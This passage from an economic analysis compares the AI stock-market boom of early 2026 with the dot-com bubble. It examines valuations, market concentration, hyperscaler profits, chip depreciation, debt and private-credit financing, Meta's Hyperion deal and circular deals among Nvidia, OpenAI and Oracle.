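Other analysts get quite different results. *Global Equities Views*, an undated outlook from J.P. Morgan Asset Management, put a sustainable ratio for large US companies at about 18 times forward earnings, when the market was at more than 22. That is an overvaluation of over 20%, as large as the IMF's estimate for 1999. J.P. Morgan's researchers would surely have found a bigger gap in 2000, so their estimate does not show that the AI boom had already matched the dot-com boom.

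A fairer test uses the same benchmark for both dates. The table shows how far the actual forward ratios of 25.2 and 22.1 were above each of three assumed fair ratios.

| Assumed fair ratio | Overvaluation, March 2000 | Overvaluation, January 2026 | 2026 as a share of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 (thirty-year average) | 47% | 28% | 61% |
| 18 (J.P. Morgan Asset Management) | 40% | 23% | 57% |
| 20 (roughly the IMF's implied value) | 26% | 10.5% | 40% |

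The overvaluation in January 2026 could be anywhere from about 10% to 28%, but it stays between 40% and 61% of the dot-com figure. "About half" is therefore more robust than the 10% and 20% it is probably based on. The table also somewhat overstates the AI boom's overvaluation relative to the dot-com boom's, because it uses the same fair ratio for both dates, although higher interest rates in 2000 justified a lower ratio then.

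One weakness of the IMF's model that this exercise does not capture is that it estimates fair value from only the last five years. The regression treats the average relationship between prices and profits in those years as correct, so if shares stay too expensive for several years, the fair value rises too. By January 2026 the five-year average of the S&P 500's forward ratio was 20.0, close to the IMF's implied fair value. The model can detect that prices have risen above their recent relationship with profits, but it is poorly suited to detecting that they have been too high for the whole period. The same bias would have lowered the estimate of overvaluation for 1999, after almost five years of boom, so it may distort the comparison less than it distorts either figure.

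Another weakness is that the model treats analysts' forecasts as a fundamental. In a boom, analysts tend to raise their forecasts and to agree with one another, and both tendencies raise the model's estimate of fair value. If the forecasts are part of the bubble, the model will not detect that part. Antoshin and colleagues tried to keep market prices out of their measures of fundamentals as far as possible, but the measures still reflect market sentiment. They warn that the results depend on which fundamentals staff choose and how they define them.

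The model's record also calls for caution. In September 2019 it put US shares 15.1% above fair value, according to Antoshin and colleagues. That is about three quarters of the IMF's later figure of 20% for 1999, though the comparison is only indicative because the two versions of the model differ. Hardly anyone believed at the time, or has claimed since, that shares in 2019 were that overvalued relative to the dot-com boom. The S&P 500 did fall by 34% in early 2020, but because of the pandemic, and by January 2022 it was at 4,797, some 40% above its pre-pandemic high.

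Overvaluation is also a poor guide to how far shares will fall, so a market that is half as overvalued as another will not necessarily fall half as far. A market 20% above fair value would return to it after a drop of about 17%. The S&P 500 fell by 49% after March 2000 because profits fell too, which lowered fair value.

### The weight of the largest companies

The IMF's estimate covers the broad index, but a few companies increasingly determined its movements. In October the IMF put the weight of the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) at 33% of the S&P 500. On January 16, 2026, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft alone made up 19.8% of the index, according to *S&P 500 Earnings* (2026), a market commentary on Investing.com.

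Technology's share of the index was about the same in both booms, but fewer companies make up that share in the AI boom. The IMF measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' weights, so large companies count for much more than small ones. One divided by the result is the number of equally sized companies that would be just as concentrated. For a 500-company index in which seven companies shared 33% equally and the other 493 shared the rest equally, that number would be about 60. The IMF found concentration in the S&P 500 at a record in October 2025 and substantially higher than during the dot-com bubble. According to figures in its April 2026 report, US concentration was at the 97.7th percentile of its history. Among the six major markets it compared, only South Korea's concentration was higher relative to its own past.

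The stock market had already become more concentrated in its largest companies during the AI boom than it had during the dot-com boom. That alone is weak evidence of whether prices were too high, because large companies may earn large profits. At the end of March 2026, the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 accounted for 37.9% of its value and 33.2% of its past year's earnings, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. Investors were paying more per dollar of profit for these companies than for the others, but most of their weight in the index reflected what they earned.

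Shares outside the ten largest companies were also expensive. The ten largest traded at 23.0 times forecast earnings, 11% above their average since 1996, and the other 490 or so traded at 18.0 times, 13% above theirs. These figures date from after technology shares fell early in the year, so the ten largest would have looked relatively more expensive in January, but high valuations had still spread well beyond AI.

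The concentration is clearest in the gains. From the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, the Magnificent Seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the S&P 500 rose by about 43%, based on yearly returns in the *Guide to the Markets*. The whole index rose by 77%. This concentration makes the broad estimate of overvaluation less reassuring. A fund tracking the S&P 500 put about a third of its savers' money into seven companies, most of them betting on AI, and disappointment with the technology would have hurt them all at once.

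### Whether high profit margins could last

Nearly every argument that share prices were less stretched than in 2000 depends on profits. Adrian said in October that the boom was "not a bubble, it is actual profits", but added that future profits could disappoint. The S&P 500's profit margin, the share of sales that companies keep as profit, was 14.1% in the last quarter of 2025, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. FactSet reported at the end of January that the margin was the highest in more than fifteen years.

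Profit margins have widened over the last quarter of a century, although economists have traditionally expected high margins to attract competitors and fall back. Earnings per share in the S&P 500 grew by an average of 7.6% a year between 2001 and 2025, and wider margins contributed 2.4 percentage points of that. Measuring from 2001, a recession year, exaggerates the rise in margins. But margins also rose because software and chip-design companies, which can add customers at little extra cost, now make up more of the index than low-margin manufacturers once did. If that change lasts, the ratio of share values to output will also stay higher.

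The record doesn't justify expecting profit margins to keep widening, but January's prices seem to have reflected that expectation. Analysts then expected earnings to grow by 14.4% in 2026, according to FactSet. By the end of March they expected 16.6%, with more than half of that coming from wider margins. If margins had stayed level, the forward price-earnings ratio of 22.1 would have been about 24. If forecast earnings had been 12% lower, the ratio would have been 25.2, the same as at the dot-com peak. A 12% gap is not large, given how far forecasts missed in 2000.

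The IMF made a similar point in April with a more demanding calculation. It estimated that earnings per share would have to grow by almost 30% a year for the S&P 500 and 35% for the Nasdaq for price-earnings ratios to return to their ten-year medians by 2027. This result is hard to reproduce, because at unchanged share prices, forecast earnings would need to be only 18% higher to bring a forward ratio of 22.1 down to its ten-year average of 18.8. The IMF may have assumed further rises in share prices or used a different ratio. Either way, analysts' forecasts were too low for price-earnings ratios to return to their medians that quickly.

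High profits also go with low wages. Gourinchas said in Brussels that the share of US income going to workers was at an all-time low, according to the IMF transcript. A tighter labor market, higher corporate taxes or stronger unions could shift some of that income back to workers. But he also said that American importers and retailers had so far absorbed much of the cost of tariffs, and he expected them to pass part of it on to customers in 2026. That would help margins outside technology, where analysts had been cutting their forecasts while raising those for the Magnificent Seven.

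An investment boom also temporarily inflates profits through ordinary accounting. Suppose a chip maker sells chips that cost it $20 billion to make for $50 billion. It reports $30 billion of profit immediately. Its customers spread the $50 billion cost over five years, so they report only $10 billion of it in the first year. The companies' combined profits therefore rise by $20 billion before the chips have generated any revenue for the customers. If the customers buy no chips the next year, the chip maker loses its $30 billion profit, but the customers still report a $10 billion cost. Unless AI services bring in enough revenue by then, combined profits that year are lower than if nobody had bought the chips.

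## Profits of the companies behind the boom in January 2026

Gourinchas said in Brussels that many of the companies investing in AI were "actually quite profitable". The largest were very profitable. Nvidia and the four biggest hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers) together earned about $510 billion after tax in 2025. But the hyperscalers made most of their profit from businesses older than the AI boom, such as advertising, office software and ordinary cloud computing, and the best-known developers of AI models were losing money. The companies' profits therefore support his statement but don't show whether their investments in AI were profitable.

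### What the five companies earned

The figures below come from the results of Nvidia (2026), Microsoft (2026), Amazon (2026), Meta (2026) and Alphabet. Alphabet's net income and earnings per share come from the business news site Verdict. The companies published their results in the weeks after Gourinchas's remark, but the results cover the period he was describing. Nvidia's year ended on January 25, 2026. Microsoft's accounting year ends in June, so its row shows the total for the four quarters of 2025. The price-earnings ratios use closing share prices on December 31, 2025.

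| Company | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating income ($ billion) | Net income ($ billion) | Price-earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 215.9 | 130.4 | 120.1 | 38 |
| Microsoft | 305.5 | 142.6 | 119.3 | 30 |
| Alphabet | 402.8 | 129.0 | 132.2 | 29 |
| Amazon | 716.9 | 80.0 | 77.7 | 32 |
| Meta | 201.0 | 83.3 | 60.5 | 28 |

These ratios are higher than the S&P 500's, which was about 25 on the past year's earnings, but not by much for companies growing this fast. Nvidia's net income rose by 65% in a year.

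Net income is a slightly unreliable guide here because it includes changes in the value of what a company owns. Alphabet's net income was larger than its operating income because its other income, much of it gains on stakes in private companies such as Anthropic, exceeded its tax bill. Its net income rose by 32%, while its operating income rose by 15%. Amazon had $14.9 billion of non-operating income, most of it from its stake in Anthropic, and Nvidia gained $8.9 billion on shares in other companies. Microsoft booked a pre-tax gain of $10 billion when OpenAI reorganized its ownership in October 2025. GeekWire, a technology news site, noted that the resulting 60% jump in quarterly earnings per share "doesn't really reflect its underlying business". Excluding the gain, earnings per share rose by 24%.

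So investors' enthusiasm for two loss-making AI developers was raising the reported profits of the companies that had bought stakes in them. If the developers' valuations fell, some of those gains would turn into losses. Meta's figure, by contrast, understates its profit because of a one-off tax charge. Meta says its tax rate for the year would have been 13% without the charge. At that rate, it would have earned about $75 billion and had a price-earnings ratio of about 23.

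Operating income, which avoids most of these distortions, came to $565 billion for the five companies, or 31% of sales. The claim that they are "quite profitable" therefore doesn't depend on paper gains.

It is harder to tell how much of this profit came from AI. Nvidia is the clear case, since data centers brought in 90% of its revenue. Meta got 98% of its revenue from advertising. AI probably helped it choose which ads to show, but its accounts don't separate that contribution. Amazon's cloud division made 57% of the company's operating income, but much of the division's work is storage and computing unrelated to AI. Amazon also estimated that its AI shopping assistant added nearly $12 billion in yearly sales, but that figure doesn't show how much profit the assistant added.

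Microsoft gave one of the few direct figures. According to GeekWire, it had 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. At the list price of $30 a month, those seats would bring in at most $5.4 billion a year, less than 2% of Microsoft's revenue.

### New listings and Cisco in the dot-com boom

The companies behind the AI boom are usually contrasted with dot-com companies that had no profits, which is a fair description of the new companies of that period. Jay Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted 370 technology companies that went public in the United States in 1999 and 261 in 2000. In both years, only 14% of them had made a profit in the twelve months before listing, compared with 71% in 1995.

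A low share of profitable companies among new listings doesn't by itself indicate a bubble, though. The share was 15% in 2018, which isn't generally remembered as a bubble year, and 24% in 2025. The companies that went public in 1999 stand out more for their number, their size and the prices investors paid for them.

| Technology listings | 1999 | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 370 | 261 | 34 |
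| Share with a profit | 14% | 14% | 24% |
| Median yearly sales (2024 dollars) | $22.7 million | $22.7 million | $89.7 million |
| Median age | 4 years | 5 years | 12 years |
| Median price-to-sales ratio at the first market price | 43.0 | 49.5 | 13.7 |

But these newcomers made up only a small part of the stock market. Ritter's totals for the technology companies that listed in 1999 and 2000 add up to $967 billion at their first market prices. That is about 5% of the value of all US shares at the peak, assuming the market was worth around 180% of GDP. The real share was higher, because many of the 1999 listings rose much further afterwards and the total leaves out unprofitable companies that had listed earlier. Even so, losses at these companies alone could not have halved the market's value, and profitable companies fell too.

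Cisco is the best example of a profitable company whose shares collapsed after the dot-com boom. It made equipment that directs internet traffic, and in March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. In the year to July 2000, it earned $2.7 billion on revenue that had grown 55% to $18.9 billion. Its shares peaked at a close of $80.06 on March 27, 2000, and had fallen by 89% by October 2002. Intel and Microsoft each earned around $10 billion in 2000, but Intel's shares lost more than 80% and Microsoft's lost more than 60%.

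Cisco's shares were overpriced at their peak, and its profits then disappeared. Earnings for the year were 36 cents a share, so investors at the peak were paying more than 220 times earnings. Using the company's own adjusted earnings, which excluded acquisition costs and some other items, the ratio was about 150, which is still extreme. Many of Cisco's customers were telecommunications companies and internet start-ups that relied on outside money, and they stopped ordering when it ran out. In the spring of 2001, Cisco's revenue fell by 30% in a single quarter. It wrote off more than $2 billion of unsold stock and parts, and lost $1 billion for the year.

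In the long run, the price investors paid for Cisco's shares in 2000 mattered more than the company's profits. The shares didn't close above their 2000 peak of about $80 until December 2025. By then Cisco's profits had recovered and grown to $10.2 billion a year, nearly four times as much as in 2000, and the shares were trading at about 31 times earnings.

Nvidia's shares were much cheaper relative to its profits in January 2026 than Cisco's had been before their fall. If Nvidia's price-earnings ratio had dropped from 38 to 22 with profits unchanged, its shares would have lost 42%. If profits had also halved, they would have lost 71%. To match Cisco's 89% fall at a ratio of 22, Nvidia would have had to lose about four fifths of its profits. That was unlikely but conceivable, since Nvidia earned 75 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales in its latest quarter and sold mainly to a handful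 of customers.

Nvidia's customers were also stronger than Cisco's had been, since the largest were the hyperscalers in the table above. Its accounts show no sign that it was offering easier terms to keep orders up. Customers owed it $38.5 billion at the end of the year, equal to 56% of the last quarter's revenue, compared with 59% a year earlier. Inventory is more of a concern, because it doubled to $21.4 billion while revenue rose by 65%. A company may build up stock in this way because it expects higher sales, but those sales may not come, as happened to Cisco.

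### Losses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI boom's nearest equivalents of the dot-com newcomers, were both private in January 2026, so their losses don't appear in the index ratios that Gourinchas relied on.

Outsiders knew about the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic mostly from leaks. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, from documents the companies had shown investors, that OpenAI expected to use up about $9 billion of cash in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, and Anthropic almost $3 billion on revenue of $4.2 billion. Each therefore expected to spend about $1.70 for every dollar it took in. Anthropic expected to break even in 2028 and OpenAI around 2030.

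OpenAI's accounting losses were larger than its use of cash. They can be estimated from Microsoft's results, which have to include Microsoft's share of them. That share reduced Microsoft's net income by $0.9 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October reorganization, and at that stake the second figure implies that OpenAI lost more than $11 billion in three months. The estimate is rough, because Microsoft's stake was different before October and the loss probably included non-cash items.

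OpenAI and Anthropic together used about $12 billion in cash, just over 2% of what the five large companies earned. If the two developers had been the only weak point, the hyperscalers could have paid for their losses without much trouble. The larger problem was how much future revenue the hyperscalers expected from them.

### Who was paying for AI

At the end of 2025, Microsoft's business customers had signed contracts for $625 billion of services that it had not yet delivered, 110% more than a year earlier. According to Neowin's *Microsoft's $81B quarter not enough to offset record AI spending*, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of this backlog, and contracts with everyone else grew by 28%. OpenAI's commitment was therefore about $280 billion, more than twenty times its 2025 revenue, and OpenAI was responsible for more than three quarters of the backlog's growth. The other customers included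 Anthropic, so growth from buyers outside the AI industry was lower than 28%.

Microsoft had not counted any of this backlog as revenue or profit. But investors treated it as evidence of demand, and OpenAI could pay only if it grew enormously or kept raising money from investors. Amazon reported in its results that OpenAI was among its new cloud customers and that Anthropic was training its models on a cluster of more than 500,000 of Amazon's own chips. None of the hyperscalers published how much of its current cloud revenue came from AI developers, so outsiders could not tell how much of the growth would last if the developers ran short of cash. Some hyperscalers also owned shares in the developers, and these circular deals made the demand even harder to judge.

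Ordinary businesses would eventually have to pay for most of the AI boom, and in January 2026 few reported much benefit from AI. In the accounting firm PwC's yearly survey of chief executives, published that month, 56% said AI had so far neither raised their companies' revenue nor lowered their costs. Only 12% said it had done both. Executives may misjudge what a new technology has done for them, and firms often reorganize for years before they profit from one. The survey is therefore better evidence of why buyers might hesitate to spend more than of whether AI works. The IMF had noted similar doubts among investors.

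When Nvidia presented its results in February, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of his customers that he was "confident in their cash flow growing" (Fortune, 2026). He argued that AI services run on computing power, so a company that buys more of it can sell more, and that businesses had begun to find AI agents useful. Amazon's cloud revenue had just grown by 24%, its fastest growth in 13 quarters, and Microsoft's Azure revenue by 39%. If demand exceeds supply, each new chip brings in revenue, and the growth figures support Huang on that point. However, they don't separate sales to ordinary businesses from sales to AI developers spending their investors' money.

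### How long the chips last

Companies spread the cost of their chips over several years, a practice called depreciation, and choose the number of years within limits their auditors accept. In their January blog post for the IMF, Gourinchas and Adrian warned that profits "could become sensitive to assumptions around depreciation schedules" for advanced processors.

Suppose a hypothetical company buys $60 billion of chips. It subtracts $10 billion from profit each year if it expects them to last six years, or $20 billion if it expects them to last three. Its reported profit for the year differs by $10 billion, even though it spends the same cash on the same chips in both cases.

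The difference builds up if the company keeps buying. The table assumes that it spends another $60 billion at the start of every year.

| Year | Depreciation over six years ($ billion) | Depreciation over three years ($ billion) | Difference in profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

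If spending is steady, the choice matters most in year three and stops mattering after six years. The AI boom was three years old in January 2026, and actual spending was rising steeply, which makes the gap larger and longer-lasting.

The companies had yet to deduct much of the boom's cost from their profits. Meta's depreciation was $18.6 billion in 2025, while its capital expenditure was $72.2 billion. At Amazon the figures were $65.8 billion and $131.8 billion. Some of that spending went on land and buildings, which last for decades, but a large share went on chips and servers. Converge Digest, a networking trade publication, reported that about two thirds of Microsoft's $37.5 billion capital expenditure in the last quarter of 2025 went on short-lived assets. At that rate Microsoft would buy $100 billion of them in a year. Depreciation on those assets would be about $17 billion a year if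 spread over six years and about $33 billion a year if spread over three. The difference equals 12% of Microsoft's operating income in 2025.

The investor Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against US mortgages before 2008, brought the argument to a wide audience in November 2025. He wrote on X that the hyperscalers were depreciating their equipment over too many years, given its product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 Meta would overstate its profits by about 21% and Oracle by about 27%. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares, so he stood to gain if his argument lowered their price.

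Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because that is how long they use them. It said its A100 chips, which date from 2020, were still heavily used. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, made a similar case, saying it had rented out older chips again at close to the original price when a contract ended. Owners can train new models on the newest chips and move older ones to less demanding work, such as answering users' questions. Nvidia and CoreWeave had at least as much at stake as Burry, but the rental prices are evidence for the longer estimates of how long chips stay useful.

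The hyperscalers disagreed about how long their servers would last. In January 2025 Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, and expected the change to cut that year's depreciation by $2.9 billion. In the same month Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. Alphabet and Microsoft assumed lives of up to six years.

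Nvidia's own marketing is perhaps the best argument that AI chips have a short useful life. In its February results, the company promised that its next generation of chips would cut the cost of producing AI output to as little as a tenth of the current level. Even if the real gain is much smaller, owners of old chips will have to compete with companies whose costs are far lower.

Whether that makes the old chips worthless depends on how scarce computing power is. An owner will keep an old chip running as long as it earns more than its electricity and space cost. When demand for computing exceeds supply, as it did in January 2026, even a slow chip can earn that much. If demand fell short, rental prices would drop and owners would switch off the oldest chips first. The six-year assumption was therefore reasonable only if the boom continued.

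Spread evenly over three years, Burry's estimate of $176 billion is about $59 billion a year, or 13% of the combined operating income of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2025. They would still have been very profitable, so Gourinchas's statement holds even if Burry was right about the chips. The greater danger was the timing of write-offs. In the invented example, a company that has used the six-year schedule and finds after three years that its first chips are useless must write off the remaining $30 billion at once. The IMF's January update lists "rapid obsolescence of unused or misaligned assets" among the costs of a disappointment with AI. Companies would then report those write-offs in the same quarters that their AI revenue was falling.

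## Cash, borrowing and deals between AI companies in January 2026

Depreciation spreads the cost of a chip over several years, but the buyer pays upfront. Until 2025 the hyperscalers paid mostly with cash from their own operations, which was a good reason to think the AI boom was safer than the telecommunications boom of the 1990s. In January 2026 four of the five largest still paid this way, though Amazon only barely, but Oracle and the AI developers did not. Lenders were funding a growing share of the data centers.

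### Capital expenditure against operating cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before the company invests any of it. The table compares the combined operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their combined capital expenditure. The cash flow figures come from Calcbench's *The Stunning Capex of AI Hyperscalers in Context* (2026), with those for 2023 and 2024 calculated from its growth rates. Rounding could make the 2024 figure wrong by about $20 billion. The capital expenditure figures come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

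| Five hyperscalers ($ billion) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 395 | about 490 | 603 |
| Capital expenditure | 154 | 241 | 416 |
| Cash left over | 241 | about 250 | 187 |
| Capital expenditure as share of cash flow | 39% | about 49% | 69% |

Vanguard's totals appear to cover the same five companies. Figures in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for the four companies other than Oracle add up to $147 billion in 2023 and $228 billion in 2024. Subtracting these sums from Vanguard's totals leaves a plausible amount for Oracle.

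In 2024 spending and cash flow grew by similar amounts, so the companies had about as much left over as before. In 2025 spending rose by $175 billion, but cash flow rose by only about $113 billion. The companies needed what was left for dividends, acquisitions and share buybacks, and they freed up some cash by cutting buybacks. Gross buybacks fell by 15% in 2025, according to Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, and Meta bought back no shares in the last quarter.

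J.P. Morgan Asset Management concludes that this boom, unlike earlier infrastructure booms, is funded mainly by cash flow. That was true of the five companies together, which could have paid for everything they built in 2025 without borrowing.

The companies differed widely, however. Meta had $43.6 billion left from operating cash flow of $115.8 billion. Amazon took in $139.5 billion and had $11.2 billion left, down from $38.2 billion a year earlier. Calcbench points out that Amazon's capital expenditure exceeded its operating cash flow in both 2021 and 2022. The company recovered, so its thin margin is less alarming than it looks. Oracle spent more than it took in and had no history of recovering from such a shortfall.

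Figures like these can also understate what a company has committed to spend. Under a finance lease, a company takes on years of payments for equipment but pays little when it signs. The research group Epoch AI leaves such leases out of its comparison because it is comparing cash with cash.

### Whether planned investment would "vastly exceed" cash flow

For the hyperscalers as a group, Gourinchas's warning in Brussels that planned investment would "vastly exceed" cash flow was too strong.

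The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cites industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. That averages more than $1 trillion a year, compared with the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow of $603 billion in 2025. But their cash flow was growing by an average of 18.7% a year, according to Calcbench. At that rate, it would total about $5.2 trillion from 2026 to 2030, roughly the estimated cost of the infrastructure.

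They would not spend all of it on AI, and other companies did much of the construction. The Bank of England expected about half of the money to come from outside sources, mostly as debt. By its figures, AI companies would need to raise about $500 billion a year.

The calculation also assumes that cash flow keeps growing at a rate that AI would have to help sustain. Epoch AI fitted trends to the five companies' accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 and found that operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and cash capital expenditure by about 70%. If both trends had continued, spending would have overtaken cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calls this an extrapolation, not a forecast, but it explains why Gourinchas was worried about companies whose accounts still looked healthy.

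For Oracle and the AI developers, "vastly" was fair. OpenAI had promised its suppliers many times its yearly revenue.

### The turn to bonds and private credit

Companies that need outside money can sell new shares or borrow. In January 2026 borrowing was easier, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. AI share prices were volatile, and new shares would have diluted existing owners' stakes. The hyperscalers also had room to borrow because they had long carried less debt relative to their assets than other US companies.

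Most of this borrowing was in ordinary bonds. The five companies sold more than $100 billion of them in 2025, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Two of the largest sales were Oracle's $18 billion in September and Meta's $30 billion in October. Most of the bonds ran for more than five years, so the companies would not need to refinance them soon. The total equals about a quarter of the year's capital expenditure, but some of the money will have gone to repay older debt, so bonds paid for a smaller share of AI spending.

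Private credit grew faster from a lower base. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds' outstanding loans to AI companies had risen from almost nothing to over $200 billion, or nearly 8% of all such lending. They thought the total could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. They defined AI companies broadly, including businesses that the data provider PitchBook files under "Big Data" and "Cloud Tech". The average loan was $169 million, far too small to build a large data center. So the $200 billion includes a good deal of lending to software companies and probably overstates private credit's direct lending for AI infrastructure.

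AI companies paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate on these loans, barely more than the 6.1 points other borrowers paid. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that this contradicts the high share prices of AI companies, and that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits. That doesn't quite follow, because a lender can get back no more than the loan and the interest, while a shareholder's gain has no upper limit. A company can therefore be as likely to default as the average borrower and still have a far better chance of enormous profits. But AI borrowers were likely to get into trouble at the same time, and lenders charged almost nothing extra for that risk.

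Most private credit funds lock up their investors' money for the life of the loans, about four to eight years, so in a crisis the investors cannot all withdraw it at once as a bank's depositors can. Only about a fifth of the funds had so far lent to AI companies, and such loans made up about 5% of the average fund's lending. On this evidence, a wave of AI defaults in January 2026 would have hurt some funds badly but would not have brought down the private credit industry.

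### Meta's Hyperion data center

The largest deals did not appear in the hyperscalers' own debt figures. Meta's Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana, is the best-documented example. Meta (2025) set out the main terms in October.

Meta had begun building the campus before it transferred the land and unfinished buildings to a joint venture, in which it kept 20%. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, took the other 80% and put in about $7 billion in cash. The venture paid Meta about $3 billion. The two owners agreed to cover their shares of a total cost of about $27 billion, and Blue Owl raised part of its share by selling bonds privately to the asset manager PIMCO and others. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, according to Fortune (2025).

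Meta will rent the whole campus once it is finished. The first lease runs for only four years, with options to extend, so Meta can leave early if it no longer needs the space. Bond investors would be unlikely to lend for decades against a four-year lease, so Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost too much value, Meta must compensate the venture, up to a cap.

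Meta's announcement doesn't give the guaranteed value or the cap, but suppose they are $20 billion and $10 billion. If Meta leaves when the campus is worth $12 billion, it pays the $8 billion difference. If the campus is worth only $5 billion, Meta pays $10 billion of the $15 billion difference and the venture's investors lose the rest. Meta would be most likely to leave, and the campus would be worth least, after a collapse in demand for AI, so the payment would fall due when Meta could least easily afford it.

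The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". Meta pays rent for years instead of a large sum upfront, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet, but the venture's lenders are relying mainly on Meta. Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s $27B Hyperion Campus* says the deal attracted Blue Owl because it offered contracted income from a single strong tenant.

The hidden amount was manageable for Meta. The company reported long-term debt of $58.7 billion and $81.6 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025. Adding the entire $27 billion cost of Hyperion, which overstates the obligation, would raise the debt to about $86 billion, or nine months of operating cash flow. The structure matters more because other companies could copy it and because it distorts comparisons of leverage. Meta's balance sheet left out a commitment that could equal almost half of its reported long-term debt.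 Meta used the same structure again in 2026 for a campus in El Paso, with BlackRock as its partner and $12.5 billion of debt.

The $27 billion covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, which the bonds paid for, but not the shorter-lived chips. Aldasoro and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of a data center's cost and the IT equipment for the rest. The rule fits Hyperion only loosely, but it suggests that filling the campus could cost tens of billions of dollars more.

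Hyperion also shows why the IMF was watching for opaque financing and unclear exposures. The bonds were sold privately, banks often provide credit lines to such ventures, and the final holders may include insurers whose customers don't know about the investment. The IMF blamed opaque financing, lax lending standards and other weaknesses for the September 2025 failures of two US companies outside the AI industry, the car-parts supplier First Brands and the car lender Tricolor. It said these problems had become more common as private credit grew.

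### Oracle's dependence on OpenAI

Oracle was in a much weaker position than Meta. It had built its cloud business cheaply, partly by renting space in other companies' data centers. S&P Global (2025) reported in December that this was about to change because of Stargate. In that project, Oracle was working with OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build very large data centers, including one in Abilene, Texas. Oracle's operating cash flow had comfortably covered its capital expenditure until 2024, when spending soared, as it did again in 2025.

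Oracle borrowed to build data centers for one customer, OpenAI, which would not pay to use them until they were built. OpenAI had promised Oracle about $300 billion, according to Bahure in *The economics of the AI boom*. That is 23 times OpenAI's revenue in 2025. If OpenAI later failed to pay, Oracle would still owe its lenders, and it would have to find another tenant for buildings designed for AI just after the best-known AI developer had run out of money.

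The price of credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against default, rose for the hyperscalers in late 2025. The BIS found the largest increases among those with lower credit ratings, and Oracle's rating was the lowest of the five. Swap prices are a noisy measure of default risk because they can also rise when banks that have lent a lot want protection, but investors still priced Oracle's debt as riskier than Microsoft's.

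### How a circular deal works

OpenAI's promises to Oracle were part of a larger circle. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI built data centers filled with Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia later put in $30 billion. Suppose that $10 billion of this money goes all the way round:

1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion and receives shares in return.
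2. OpenAI pays the $10 billion to Oracle for computing.
3. Oracle spends it on Nvidia's chips.
4. Nvidia records $10 billion of revenue.

Nvidia has its cash back and also owns the shares. At its recent gross margin of 75%, the chips cost about $2.5 billion to make, so it reports a gross profit of $7.5 billion. In effect, Nvidia has exchanged $2.5 billion of chips, at cost, for a stake in OpenAI recorded in Nvidia's accounts at $10 billion. The sale is real, but Nvidia is $7.5 billion better off only if the stake is really worth $10 billion. In practice, Nvidia gets back less than the full amount, because OpenAI and Oracle also have to pay for staff, electricity and buildings.

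Nvidia's investment in OpenAI was too small to explain Nvidia's results. Even if the whole $30 billion had returned to Nvidia as sales in a single year, it would have equaled 14% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. The promise of Nvidia's money probably had a larger effect on other companies' plans, because it made OpenAI's orders look more certain, and suppliers relied on those orders when they borrowed and built.

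Such deals also have an ordinary business case. A supplier that expects its customer to grow may want a share of the growth, and a customer that is short of cash may prefer to pay partly in shares. Because Nvidia bought shares and did not lend, OpenAI would not default on anything if the investment failed, and Nvidia could afford the loss.

The IMF worried that circular deals are opaque and that they concentrate risk. Nvidia's shares, Oracle's bonds and a stake in a fund that lends to data centers may all depend on OpenAI paying its bills, so an investor who holds all three may be less diversified than it seems. Bahure puts OpenAI's commitments to its suppliers at about $1.15 trillion over the next decade, including about $350 billion to the chip designer Broadcom. The total averages about $115 billion a year, nearly nine times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

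Some of these commitments were less firm than the headline figures suggest. Nvidia had only said it intended to invest when it announced its investment, and the companies could renegotiate if demand fell short. Renegotiating would help OpenAI but not a supplier that had already borrowed to build.

### Telecommunications debt from 1996 to 2002

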